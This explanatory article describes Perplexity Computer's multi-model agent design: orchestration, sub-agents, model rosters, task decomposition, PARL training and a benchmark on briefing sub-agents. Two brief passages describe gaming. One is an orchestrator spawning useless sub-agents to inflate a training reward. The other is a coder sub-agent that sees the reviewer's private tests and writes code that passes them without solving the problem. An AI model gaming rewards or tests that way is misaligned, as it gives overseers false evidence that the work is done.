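# How Perplexity Computer divides one request among nineteen AI models

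## What is Perplexity Computer?

Perplexity Computer is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. The American search company Perplexity launched it on 25 February 2026. The user describes the finished product they want, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a website. Computer breaks the job into subtasks, gives each one to an AI model, and returns a single piece of work. At launch it could use 19 models from several companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

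### Language models and the agent loop

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. It works in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Software converts the incoming text, called the prompt, into a sequence of tokens. The model then generates new tokens one at a time, and the software converts them into text. Model makers also measure and bill use by the token.

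Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both the prompt and the reply. A model also keeps no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. So each prompt has to contain everything the model needs for its next step, including the record of its earlier steps.

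A model cannot open a web page or save a file on its own, but it can write a request for another program to do so, in a format that program recognises. This request, known as a tool call, names the tool and gives its inputs. The tool might be a web search, a command line or a link to somebody's calendar. Ordinary software then carries out the request.

An agent is a model that works with tools in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the procedure for Codex, the coding agent of OpenAI, where Bolin is an engineer:

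1. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call.
3. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The software sends the longer prompt to the model, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user without another tool call. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model's first tool call prints the file, and its text goes into the prompt so that the model can write an edit that fits. The model ends by telling the user that the diagram is in place, but the real output is the changed file.

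This design makes the prompt grow with every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and a job takes 100 steps. The last prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, then 3,000, for a total of about five million. That total rises with the square of the number of steps. Codex reduces the work in two ways. With prompt caching, the provider can reuse earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, so the work grows only in proportion to the length. With compaction, the software replaces a long conversation with a much shorter version before the context window fills up.

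Bolin lists changing models partway through a conversation among the events that cause cache misses. Bolin was writing about Codex, a different product from Computer, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent that runs the same loop. Designers of multi-model systems therefore have a reason to start each model on a short, separate conversation rather than pass one long conversation from model to model.

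### Harness, sub-agent and orchestrator

The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing tool calls and returning results. Anthropic adds that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Two products that use the same model can therefore perform quite differently. The distinction matters for Computer because Perplexity makes the harness, while other companies make all the models it named at launch.

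A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to handle one subtask. In Hugging Face's definition, it has its own model and instructions, reasons independently and returns a result, and the calling agent does not need to know how it works inside. Unlike an ordinary tool, which performs a fixed function, a sub-agent runs its own loop and may call tools or start further sub-agents. This also saves space in the caller's context window, because a sub-agent may read forty web pages to find one price and only has to return the price.

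The orchestrator is the top-level agent. In Computer, it is a model that reads the user's request, plans the work, assigns the subtasks and assembles the result. At launch, that model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Some developers use "orchestrator" only for a separate layer of control software that manages several agents as units.

### The company and the launch

Aravind Srinivas, Denis Yarats, Johnny Ho and Andy Konwinski founded Perplexity in August 2022 and released its search engine that December. The engine answers a question in writing, with citations, whereas a conventional search engine returns a list of links. At first, Perplexity used other companies' language models to write the answers and relied on Google and Bing for search results. By February 2026, its executives were telling reporters that it no longer used either company's services for its index, according to VentureBeat,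 a technology news site that attended the briefing. Perplexity has also adapted some openly available models for its own use, but paying subscribers could still choose among other companies' leading models.

Computer grew out of that choice. Srinivas, the chief executive, told Fortune that more than half of Perplexity's business users already selected several models within a single working day (Goldman, 2026, *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment*). Computer automates that switching. "The orchestration is the product," Srinivas said in the same interview. "The model is a tool." Perplexity is betting that models are growing more specialised, so no single one will be the best at everything. Jones (2026), in *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent*, saw the main risk as models becoming interchangeable, which would leave a service that picks between them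 with little to sell.

Perplexity described Computer as "a general-purpose digital worker". It ran on remote servers, so a user could start a job from a phone or from the messaging service Slack and leave it running in the background. At first, Perplexity offered Computer only to subscribers to Max, its $200-a-month plan, and promised access for its Pro and Enterprise customers within weeks.

Perplexity also said that Computer could work for hours or even months. Jones rightly attributes this claim to the company, because no outsider could have watched a months-long run by launch day. The claim is more plausible if "months" includes standing jobs as well as continuous work. Perplexity's help page, *What is Computer?*, lists scheduled tasks, morning briefings and the monitoring of email or flight status among Computer's uses. Such a job can stay open for months while the models work for a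 few minutes a day.

Reporters compared Computer with two other agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, runs on the user's machine with broad access to its files and settings. Srinivas called this less safe than Perplexity's approach. Claude Cowork, a workplace product from Anthropic, relies on Anthropic's own models.

Several facts from launch day have since gone out of date. Karo (2026), in *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, a review on the newsletter Product with Attitude, gives a timeline:

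- On 13 March Perplexity opened Computer to all Pro subscribers.
- On 16 April it released Personal Computer, a version for the Mac that can use local files and applications.
- On 4 May it made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the default orchestrator in place of Claude Opus 4.7, which had itself succeeded Opus 4.6. That made three orchestrators in 68 days.
- On 20 October it added a local mode for the Mac.

Computer launched as a cloud service and still runs in the cloud by default, but it also has a local mode. In that mode, the model and the agent both run on the user's machine, and data goes to the cloud only with the user's approval, according to *Perplexity Computer’s Local-First Approach to Agents* (Voorhees, 2026).

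### From request to deliverable

Perplexity's help page gives the example of a user who asks Computer to research their company's top five competitors, compare their pricing, make a slide deck of the findings and email it to the team. The orchestrator reads the request and draws up a plan, which might contain one research subtask for each competitor, then a comparison, then the slides. Routing assigns a model to each subtask, and the orchestrator starts a sub-agent for each one. The sub-agents work in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine that runs the task's code and holds its files. According to Techzine, a European technology site, the sandbox includes a web browser, one sub-agent can draft a document while another collects the data for it, and Computer starts extra sub-agents when it runs into a problem. Computer puts the research into a comparison table and turns the table into a slide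 deck, which is the deliverable, the finished product that the user receives. It emails the deck from the user's Gmail account through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in an outside service.

The company's example does not include the number of sub-agents or the models they run on. The guess of one sub-agent per competitor is based on *Perplexity Computer Review* (Moore, 2026), which describes Computer starting ten sub-agents, each with its own model, to research ten competitors in a shared workspace.

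### Where the information comes from

Perplexity has published only part of Computer's design, and what the public knows comes from sources of uneven quality.

Most of the early information came from Perplexity executives, in interviews, posts on X and the press briefing. They know the system, but they are also selling it. At the briefing, for example, they said that two models handled more than 90 percent of business tasks on Perplexity in January 2025, and that by December no model handled more than 25 percent. They offered this as evidence that models are specialising, but VentureBeat reports that they attributed part of the shift to Perplexity's own routing software. The figures therefore partly reflect how Perplexity chose to distribute the work, and they don't show by themselves that the results improved.

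News reports from launch week mostly repeat what the company announced, and they do not always agree. Techzine says Google's Gemini does deep research and also creates sub-agents, while VentureBeat and Goldman credit it only with the research, so it is unclear from these reports which model starts the sub-agents.

Later company documents, such as help pages and the changelog, are better evidence of what Perplexity offers at a given date, but less useful for learning how Computer works. *What is Computer?* describes sub-agents by the job they do, such as market research or news monitoring, without naming any of the models that power them. Perplexity revises these pages as the product changes, so an undated page is weak evidence of how Computer worked in February.

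In a teardown, outside engineers try to work out a product's design from what it exposes while running, such as the files and programs in its sandbox. Teardowns can reveal details that the company never announced, but each one covers only the version running that day, and the engineers have to infer what the files are for.

Reviewers report what happened when they gave Computer real work. Moore used it for several days in its first week or so, and Karo used it almost daily for nine months. Moore's employer, Builder.io, sells a competing tool for building websites, and the review ends by recommending it, which is a reason for some caution about the review's criticisms of Computer as a web developer. Moore's praise for the orchestration carries more weight because it goes against that commercial interest. Moore also called the product a black box because users can't watch live as it works in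 a cloud sandbox. Reviews are therefore good evidence about results, delays and cost, but much weaker evidence about why Computer gave a subtask to a particular model.

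## Which models are the nineteen, and what does each do?

Perplexity said at launch that Computer used nineteen models, but it did not publish the full list. News reports from that week name the same six models or model families, and VentureBeat and Goldman describe what each one does.

| Model | Maker | Job in Computer at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Orchestration and coding |
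| Gemini | Google | Deep research |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Long-context recall and wide web search |
| Grok | xAI | Quick, light tasks |
| Nano Banana | Google | Images |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | Video |

These reports leave about 13 of the 19 models unnamed. AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, made the same count and noted that Perplexity had not disclosed the others individually. The count is approximate because only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Veo 3.1 are exact versions. Gemini, Grok and Nano Banana are model families, so if Computer uses two Gemini models, that one name covers two of the 19.

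### What the jobs involve

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code as well as acting as the orchestrator. Sometimes the code is what the user wants, such as a website, but often it is a means to something else. A short script can clean up a table of figures or draw a chart from it.

In deep research, a model uses what it has read to choose its next web search, which suits a question such as why a company lost money last year. Perplexity's Deep Research feature, which predates Computer, runs dozens of searches and reads hundreds of sources, according to *Perplexity Computer*, a teardown on a site about multi-agent systems. Wide search covers many web pages at once in less depth, which suits a task such as collecting the room rates of 50 hotels.

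Long-context recall is the ability to find and use details from a very long prompt, such as one clause in a 300-page contract. A model with a large context window can accept a long document and still miss something in the middle.

Grok handled tasks where speed mattered more than depth, which Jones describes as quick searches. Small delays add up in an agent. If a job has 40 short steps in a row and a faster model saves five seconds on each, the user gets the result more than three minutes sooner.

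Nano Banana generates images, and Veo 3.1 generates video clips. Claude Opus 4.6 produces text, so it can write the code for a diagram but cannot generate a photograph or a film. Computer therefore needs other models for images and video, whether or not Perplexity is right about specialisation. The case for using several models is debatable only for tasks one model could do alone, such as research, coding and writing.

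Writing is missing from the launch list, although most reports and slide decks are largely prose. At the press briefing, a senior Perplexity executive called Claude Opus 4.6 "a terrible writer", and VentureBeat adds that Gemini tends to write better. This suggests that Gemini writes some of Computer's text, but the launch coverage does not specify which model writes the final version.

### What outsiders have added

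The teardown *Perplexity Computer* has a longer roster, with 12 entries. Six of them match the launch reports, sometimes with a more exact version, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro for Gemini. The other six are:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.6** (Anthropic), for general subtasks, coding and building websites
- **Claude Haiku 4.5** (Anthropic), for light tasks in a web browser
- **Gemini 3 Flash** (Google), for browser work with many repeated steps
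- **GPT-5.3 Codex** (OpenAI), for writing and debugging code
- **ElevenLabs TTS v3** (ElevenLabs), for turning text into speech
- **Sonar** (Perplexity), a group of models that answer questions from web sources

Any of the six may have been added after launch, because the teardown mentions an event of 12 March and so describes Computer at least 15 days after its release. Sonar is the least likely to have been added later, because Perplexity's search engine already offered it in December 2025, according to First AI Movers' *What AI models are available in Perplexity?* However, the search engine and Computer have separate lists of models.

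Much of this longer list comes from an earlier teardown by Ajit Singh, who worked from Computer's system prompt (its standing instructions) and its tool calls. Those are better evidence than guesswork about how the product behaves, but the list contains at least one mistake. It describes Nano Banana 2 as an internal Perplexity model and labels the entry "confirmed", but Nano Banana is Google's. Other entries labeled "confirmed" could therefore also be wrong.

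Even this roster is seven models short of 19, or somewhat fewer if each version of Sonar counts separately. A guide by Digital Applied also lists OpenAI's o3, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Large, but neither the launch reports nor the teardown mentions any of them, so they are weak candidates for the missing places.

The sources also disagree about which model does the coding. VentureBeat and Goldman say it is Claude Opus 4.6. The teardown describes two types of coding sub-agent, one running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other GPT-5.3 Codex. Tech Jack Solutions' *Perplexity Computer* (2026), a product guide that cites Perplexity's changelog for February and March, lists only the Codex model for software engineering.

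These accounts can all be true. The orchestrator could write short pieces of code itself and hand larger coding subtasks to a sub-agent. Perplexity may also have moved coding to other models in the weeks after launch. This fits the dates, since the reports that credit Opus come from launch week and the other two describe a period that runs into March.

### What the number 19 counts

Computer can call on 19 models, but one request normally uses only some of them. AlgeriaTech and Data Phoenix, an AI news site, both write "up to 19". The competitor comparison on Perplexity's help page, for example, doesn't need Veo 3.1, because the user asked for slides and an email, not a video.

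Several sub-agents can run on one model, each with its own conversation, so a job can involve dozens of sub-agents but only two or three models. The teardown pairs research sub-agents with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the ten sub-agents that Moore saw researching ten competitors could all have been running on that model.

It is less clear what Perplexity counts as one model. The launch total evidently includes image and video generators as well as language models. Versions of Sonar might count as one entry or several. First AI Movers lists eight models for Perplexity's search engine, but one of them, "Best", is a setting that picks a model automatically. Without the full list, nobody outside the company can check whether the 19 includes anything similar.

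### Changes since launch

Perplexity told VentureBeat that it would add models as they proved strong in particular fields and that the existing lineup would change. Its executives also said that a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) had appeared every 17.5 days on average in 2025. At that rate, about 16 more would have come out between Computer's launch and early December 2026, nearly as many as the original nineteen.

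The number of models changed quickly, from 19 in February to 20 or more in March, according to Tech Jack Solutions. *Perplexity Computer in May 2026* (Zieminski, 2026), a post in the newsletter Product with Attitude, used "19+". The same reviewer, Karo, wrote a timeline in November, so the two sources are not independent. The timeline gives 19 as the launch-day figure and describes the current product only as sub-agents running different AI models. The 19 in the product's publicity is best read as a launch figure, and the total for December is unknown.

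On 4 May, OpenAI's GPT Image 2 became Computer's default model for making and editing images, a job Nano Banana did at launch. Zieminski reports the change of default but doesn't say whether Nano Banana remained available as an alternative.

On the same day, Perplexity replaced the default orchestrator. The dated choices for that job are as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Position |
|---|---|---|
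| 25 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Default at launch |
| Before 4 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | Default after Opus 4.6 |
| 4 May | GPT-5.5 | Default for Pro and Max subscribers |
| By 29 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | Available to Max subscribers |

After the switch to GPT-5.5, the default orchestrator was not necessarily the best one for demanding users. Users could still pin Opus, or select it by hand so that Computer kept using it, and Zieminski preferred to do this for hard reasoning. By the end of the month, Perplexity had announced Claude Opus 4.8 for Max subscribers. A post on X, reproduced by the news aggregator TraeAI, recommended using it as Computer's orchestrator.

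Access to particular models also depends on the user's plan. According to Useful Machines, a technology commentary site, GPT-5.5 was announced as the default orchestrator in Computer on both Pro and Max, but the same announcement gave only Max subscribers direct use of the model. This would explain why Zieminski lists GPT-5.5, along with Claude Opus 4.7, as available only on Max.

Useful Machines considers the most important part of the change to be the separation of the model that directs the work from the models that produce the content. This separation lets Perplexity replace the orchestrator without replacing the research or video model, but a new orchestrator may plan the same request differently. One reader replied to Zieminski's post that a prompt tuned to the quirks of Opus 4.7 can stop working when the default changes, and that a user without technical training gets no warning. The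 reader advised pinning the model.

GPT-5.5 is the latest default in this sequence, but the switch was seven months old by December, so GPT-5.5 may no longer hold the position. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's customer story of 14 September, *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems*, Perplexity's co-founder Johnny Ho describes using the model to draft communications, edit working systems and monitor software. This is good evidence that Perplexity uses Astra in its own operations, but much weaker evidence about Computer, since a company can use a model for its engineering without making it the orchestrator of a product.

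Two changes in September made it even harder to describe a single roster, because two people who send Computer the same request may now be using it under quite different conditions. Nuñez (2026) reports in *Your files stay put* that since September 1, Computer has been able to pass confidential parts of a task to smaller models on the user's own Mac. According to Karo, Perplexity added an effort setting on September 17 with the levels Light, Standard, High, Ultra and Custom.

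### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply models to Perplexity and also sell products that compete with Computer. VentureBeat lists Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini. Perplexity reaches these companies' models through an API, an interface that lets one company's programs use another company's service. VentureBeat sees a risk that the model makers could restrict that access or give a competitor worse service.

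The 19 models come from far fewer companies, so the roster offers less protection against this than its size suggests. Google makes three of the six models that the launch reports name. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together make nine of the 12 entries in the teardown *Perplexity Computer*.

Computer also depended on Anthropic in its first months more than the number of models suggests. In the teardown, Claude Opus 4.6 is the orchestrator, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs three of the six types of sub-agent: coding, website building and general-purpose work. If Anthropic had withdrawn access then, Perplexity could have switched to other models, but it would have had to replace the orchestrator and the model for those three types of sub-agent at the same time.

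Srinivas told Goldman that he was not worried about any supplier limiting access. He said that Anthropic and Google had congratulated him after the launch, and that model makers benefit when their systems are part of broader workflows. If access changed, he said, Perplexity would adapt, because "the model layer is the most competitive it's ever been."

The congratulations are weak evidence that the model makers will keep supplying Perplexity, since a supplier can welcome a customer in February and see it as a threat by autumn. Their shared commercial interest is a better reason to expect it. Computer uses many tokens, which the makers charge for, so they would lose revenue by cutting Perplexity off. This deters a maker only while it earns more from Perplexity than it expects to gain by winning Computer's users for its own agent.

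Later events give some support to Srinivas's point about competition. In May, within ten weeks of launch, Perplexity switched the default orchestrator, which has the central job in the system, from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI one. It also switched the default image model from Google's to OpenAI's. But Perplexity chose to make these changes. If it suddenly lost access to a model, it would have less time to test a replacement and could not pin the old one.

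This reply is also in tension with the reason for building Computer. If Perplexity can easily replace any model, it has little to fear from its suppliers, but users gain less from a service that chooses among models. Jones saw this danger in models becoming interchangeable. If each model is much better than the rest at its own job, choosing among them is more valuable, but losing a supplier does more harm. Perplexity is safest between these extremes, where the best model for each job is worth having and the second best is good enough in an emergency.

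At the launch briefing, a Perplexity executive said of the models that "they are not commoditizing. They're specializing." Jerry Ma, the company's deputy chief technology officer, gave a more mixed account in April at a meeting of the World Intellectual Property Organization in Geneva. *The Computer, Reinvented* (Ma, 2026), his slide deck, describes model intelligence as "converging", but specialisation as sharpening and performance on individual tasks as diverging.

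Both trends can happen together. Models can have similar average scores while specialising in different tasks, just as two students can have the same average mark while one pulls ahead in mathematics and the other in history. Comparing averages would make the models look interchangeable, but comparing them by task would still show a reason to use both. The slides describe this pattern but give no measurements to support it, and Perplexity has an interest in it being true. The Decoder's *Perplexity Computer bundles rival AI models into one agentic workflow system* calls specialisation a convenient argument for a company that builds on other providers' models, but allows that it may be correct.

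### Chinese models on American servers

Perplexity has more control over some of its other models. Its executives told VentureBeat that it also uses Chinese open-source models in its orchestration stack, the software and models behind Computer. They did not name these models in that account, so they may fill some of the 13 or so unnamed places. One candidate is Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that First AI Movers lists on Perplexity's search menu in December 2025, but that does not establish that Computer used it.

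Developers usually call such models open-weight. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to turn a prompt into a reply. When a maker publishes them, another company can download the model and run it on its own hardware. The maker then does not see the prompts and cannot switch off that company's copy. With a closed model such as Claude or Gemini, Perplexity has to send requests to a service that another company controls.

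According to the executives, Perplexity makes three changes before and while it runs the Chinese models:

1. It trains them further to make their answers more accurate and to remove what the executives called "state-infused propaganda".
2. It writes its own kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chips.
3. It runs all the models' work from its own data centres in the United States.

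American hosting keeps users' prompts away from servers in China, but it doesn't change any bias in a model's weights. A downloaded model could give the same slanted answer about Chinese politics wherever it runs, and only the further training can change that. Perplexity has published its method for removing propaganda so that others can use it, which also lets outsiders examine it. Checking the result would require testing the particular models that Computer runs.

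"Own data centres" may be a loose description. The teardown *Perplexity Computer* reports that Perplexity's in-house software for running models uses clusters of Nvidia H100 chips on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. If the Chinese models run there too, Perplexity controls the software and the copies of the models but rents the machines from Amazon. The prompts could still stay in the United States.

Perplexity has also retrained GLM, another Chinese model, to work as an orchestrator. Suppliers cannot withdraw the open-weight models that Perplexity already has, so it can fall back on them. But a Chinese developer could keep its next model closed, and Perplexity would then have to improve the old one itself or look for another supplier.

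## How does one prompt become a plan of subtasks?

Computer's orchestrator divides a request into subtasks, a step engineers call decomposition. Perplexity has described this process only in outline. Sub-agents work asynchronously, so one can start or finish without waiting for all the others, and Computer creates more of them when it runs into a problem. According to VentureBeat, Perplexity says that Computer checks in with the user only when it needs input. Perplexity also says that users who want more control can assign subtasks to particular models.

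Perplexity has not published the instructions that the orchestrator follows when it plans, the format of the plan, the test for whether a subtask has failed, or any limit on the number of sub-agents. But the general technique is well documented in other systems, and it has five steps:

1. The orchestrator reads the request and works out what the finished product must contain, which limits apply and what information is missing.
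2. It lists the subtasks.
3. It works out which subtasks need the results of others.
4. It starts every subtask that isn't waiting for a result, and starts the rest as the results they need come in.
5. If a subtask fails, it tries again, changes the plan or asks the user.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models do this job, calls a system an "agent swarm" if its orchestrator creates sub-agents during the task and runs several at once. Perplexity's description of Computer fits this definition. Because no programmer sets up the team beforehand, the same prompt can lead to different plans on different days.

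### A trip to Japan as a dependency graph

VentureBeat gives the example of a user who wants a week in Japan, with flights for less than $1,200 and a day-by-day itinerary that includes restaurant bookings. The request doesn't mention hotels, which the itinerary needs, or give the departure city, the dates or the number of travellers. Computer may have some of these details in its memory of earlier sessions. It should ask for the rest before it starts, because a wrong guess about the dates would spoil most of the later work. The teardown *Perplexity Computer* lists a tool that asks the user a question and waits for the answer.

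A dependency graph shows each subtask as a point, with an arrow to every subtask that needs its result. The table shows one possible graph for the trip. The plan and durations are illustrative and do not come from Perplexity.

| Subtask | Waits for | Length in minutes | Runs from minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights: find fares under $1,200 | Nothing | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Sights: research places to visit | Nothing | 12 | 0 to 12 |
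| Restaurant list: find places that take online bookings | Nothing | 15 | 0 to 15 |
| Route: decide where to be each day | Flights, sights | 6 | 12 to 18 |
| Hotels: choose one for each stop | Route | 8 | 18 to 26 |
| Reservations: book the restaurants | Restaurant list, route | 10 | 18 to 28 |
| Itinerary: write the final document | Hotels, reservations | 5 | 28 to 33 |

A single agent that did the subtasks one at a time would take 66 minutes, the sum of their durations. With parallel work, the itinerary is ready after 33 minutes, the length of the longest chain of dependent subtasks, or critical path: 12 minutes for the sights, 6 for the route, 10 for the reservations and 5 for the itinerary.

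Extra sub-agents can't bring the total below 33 minutes unless they shorten that chain. If the restaurant list took 5 minutes instead of 15, the itinerary wouldn't be ready any sooner. Three sub-agents could each research one city's sights at the same time, cutting that subtask from 12 minutes to 4. This would save only 2 minutes overall, because planning the route would then have to wait for the flights.

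Running sub-agents asynchronously saves a little time here. Some systems run them in rounds and wait for the slowest one to finish before starting the next round. Work on the route then couldn't start until the restaurant list was finished at minute 15, even though the route doesn't depend on that list, and the whole job would take 36 minutes.

Waiting for the user can delay the job far more. According to the teardown, Computer asks for approval before purchases and other risky actions. If it asked before booking the restaurants and the user replied an hour later, the job would take 93 minutes. Running subtasks in parallel doesn't reduce the total work, so the user still pays for all 66 minutes of it.

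### Training a model to work in parallel

An orchestrator has to identify independent subtasks before it can run them in parallel, and models often fail to do so. In its announcement of the model Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot says an orchestrator that could use many sub-agents tends to fall back on a single agent, a problem it calls "serial collapse". To prevent this, Moonshot used Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training software strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

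Under PARL, the orchestrator earns points for starting sub-agents, for subtasks that the sub-agents complete, and for the quality of the final result. The points for completed subtasks discourage it from starting useless sub-agents just to raise its score. Moonshot gradually reduces the first two rewards to zero during training, so that by the end the orchestrator earns points only for the final result.

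Moonshot also measures each job by its critical path, counted in steps instead of minutes:

critical steps = the sum, over all stages, of (the orchestrator's steps + the slowest sub-agent's steps)

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps in a stage and its three sub-agents take 5, 8 and 20, the stage counts as 22 critical steps, although the models took 35 in all. Moonshot reports that parallel work cut critical steps by a factor of 3 to 4.5 in wide searches. Wide searches are a favourable case because a search for 50 separate items divides easily into independent parts.

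Moonshot developed PARL for Kimi K2.5, as InfoQ (2026) reports. A survey from May, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), also credits PARL to Moonshot. Among the industrial systems it covers, Kimi K2.5 is the only one whose maker has disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. *Perplexity's AI Runs 19 Models* (2026), an article from the AI company smallest.ai, mistakenly says that Perplexity trained Computer with PARL. Perplexity could not have trained Computer's orchestrator at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, this way because Anthropic does not publish that model's weights.

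The smallest.ai article also says that Computer turns each prompt into a graph of sequential and parallel subtasks instead of a simple list. That may well be true, but Perplexity hasn't confirmed it, and the article is poor evidence because it is wrong about PARL.

### What the orchestrator tells each sub-agent

In many systems, a sub-agent starts without any of the orchestrator's conversation. The connection between them is a prompt in ordinary language, as *SemaClaw* (2026) explains in its account of a personal agent system. *AOrchestra* (2026) defines a sub-agent by four things that the orchestrator chooses for each subtask. For the restaurant reservations in Japan, they might be:

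- **Instruction:** book one dinner for each night, and return the name, address and time of each booking
- **Context:** the route with its dates, the restaurant list, the number of travellers and any allergies
- **Tools:** a web browser and the user's calendar
- **Model:** one that is good at filling in web forms

The sub-agent doesn't receive any information left out of this package. Suppose the user mentioned a shellfish allergy earlier in the conversation. The sub-agent that searches for flights doesn't need that fact, but if the orchestrator leaves it out of the reservations prompt, the sub-agent handling reservations may book a crab restaurant.

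The alternative is to give the sub-agent a copy of the whole conversation. *The rise and fall of Fable* (Nouri, 2026) describes both options for coding agents. A copy preserves everything, but it fills much of the sub-agent's context window with material it doesn't need. The developer Willison (2026) notes that these windows generally reach about a million tokens, while tests often show better results below 200,000. Copying also loses the savings from prompt caching when the sub-agent runs on a different model, as it often does in Computer.

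*Perplexity Computer* reports that Computer's sub-agents receive only the context that the orchestrator passes to them. This claim comes from Ajit Singh's earlier teardown, not from Perplexity, but it is plausible because other systems work the same way. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns mathematics into computer-checked proofs, sub-agents have no access to the orchestrator's conversation. The orchestrator can attach background notes, such as a list of statements already shown to be false. A travel planner could similarly attach a list of restaurants that are already full.

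According to Singh's teardown, there is also a limit of two levels. The orchestrator can start sub-agents, but they can't start any of their own, so a sub-agent that gets stuck has to report back and the orchestrator decides whether to start a helper. This makes runaway growth in the number of sub-agents less likely. If ten sub-agents could each start ten more, and each of those another ten, a single request would involve 1,110 of them.

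Two other descriptions of Computer are harder to reconcile with this limit. Perplexity's help page lists "coordination agents" that manage handoffs between specialists among the sub-agents. They could do that without starting any sub-agents themselves, or the phrase may describe the orchestrator. Techzine's launch report describes Gemini as creating sub-agents, which a research sub-agent could not do under a two-level limit. Either that report is wrong or the design was different at launch.

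### Skills

For common types of work, Computer has skills, which are text files of reusable instructions, so it doesn't have to plan every job from scratch. According to the teardown, Computer comes with more than 50 skills, including ones for slides, charts and research, and loads the relevant ones automatically. Users can add their own by describing a job or uploading a file. The University of Nicosia (UNIC, 2026) considers skills one of the more useful ideas in the product because they make repeated work more predictable.

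A skill can change the plan as well as the style of the result. For example, a skill for slide decks might require an outline before any slides, which adds a subtask that every slide depends on. A research skill might require a second source for each figure, which adds a round of checking.

Skills are now common practice. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent harnesses, most of them for coding, and reports skills in the same file format in nine. It is less clear how Computer decides which skills fit a request. The teardown suggests that software matches skills to the request by meaning rather than by keywords, but labels this as an inference.

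### How well models brief their sub-agents

An orchestrator that passes only part of its context to each sub-agent has to judge which information each one needs, and most models are poor at this. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) tested 33 commercial models from 10 companies on 110 scenarios. Each scenario has two to six sub-agent roles, such as coder and reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in shuffled order. The model has to give each role only the pieces it needs, once by listing them and once by writing the prompts. One piece is always a decoy, such as advice on how to format a prompt, which may help the orchestrator but is useless to the sub-agents.

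A response passes only if every role gets exactly the right pieces. By this strict standard, the average pass rate was 17.2 percent. GPT-5.5 came first with 62.0 percent, and the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Terra, reached 42.7 percent. The table shows the best model from five of the companies:

| Model | Listing the pieces | Writing the prompts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
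| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 16.4% | 14.5% | 15.5% |

Sun and colleagues single out Claude Opus 4.8 as weak at this task despite its strength in coding. Fable 5, Anthropic's best-scoring model, passed about half as often as GPT-5.5, so Opus 4.8 did no better than that.

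The models often told sub-agents too much. When listing the pieces, they gave a role something it didn't need about 2.2 times per scenario on average, while GPT-5.5 did so about once every two scenarios. Some of these leaks are harmless, but others can ruin the work. For example, a coder that receives the private tests intended for the reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem.

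Models also left out background that several roles needed, failing to give it to reviewers 17 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the type of scenario. In the Japan example, telling the flight sub-agent about the shellfish allergy does little harm, but leaving the allergy out of the restaurant prompt does a lot.

GPT-5.5 became Computer's default orchestrator in May, and Max subscribers could soon use Opus 4.8 instead. From these results, GPT-5.5 looks like the better choice on this one skill. But orchestration also includes planning the work and judging the results, which PerspectiveGap doesn't measure.

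The benchmark has other limits. It checks the prompts but doesn't run any sub-agents with them, so it can't show how often a bad prompt leads to a bad result. The scoring software looks for distinctive phrases and can fail a prompt that puts the right information in different words. All the scenarios include a loop in which one agent criticises another's work, but Perplexity doesn't describe a typical job in Computer that way. Computer's harness may also add standard instructions for each type of sub-agent, which could make up for some of the orchestrator's omissions.

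### Fixed plans and step-by-step planning

Even a well-briefed sub-agent can fail. Suppose there are no flights to Japan under $1,200. The route, hotels, reservations and itinerary all depend on the flights, so they have to wait, but the research on sights and restaurants is still useful. The orchestrator could try other dates or a nearby airport, but it shouldn't raise the price limit without asking, because the user set it. According to the teardown, which cites Perplexity's blog, Computer's extra sub-agents can look for missing information or write code to get past a problem, and Computer turns to the user only if it is truly stuck.

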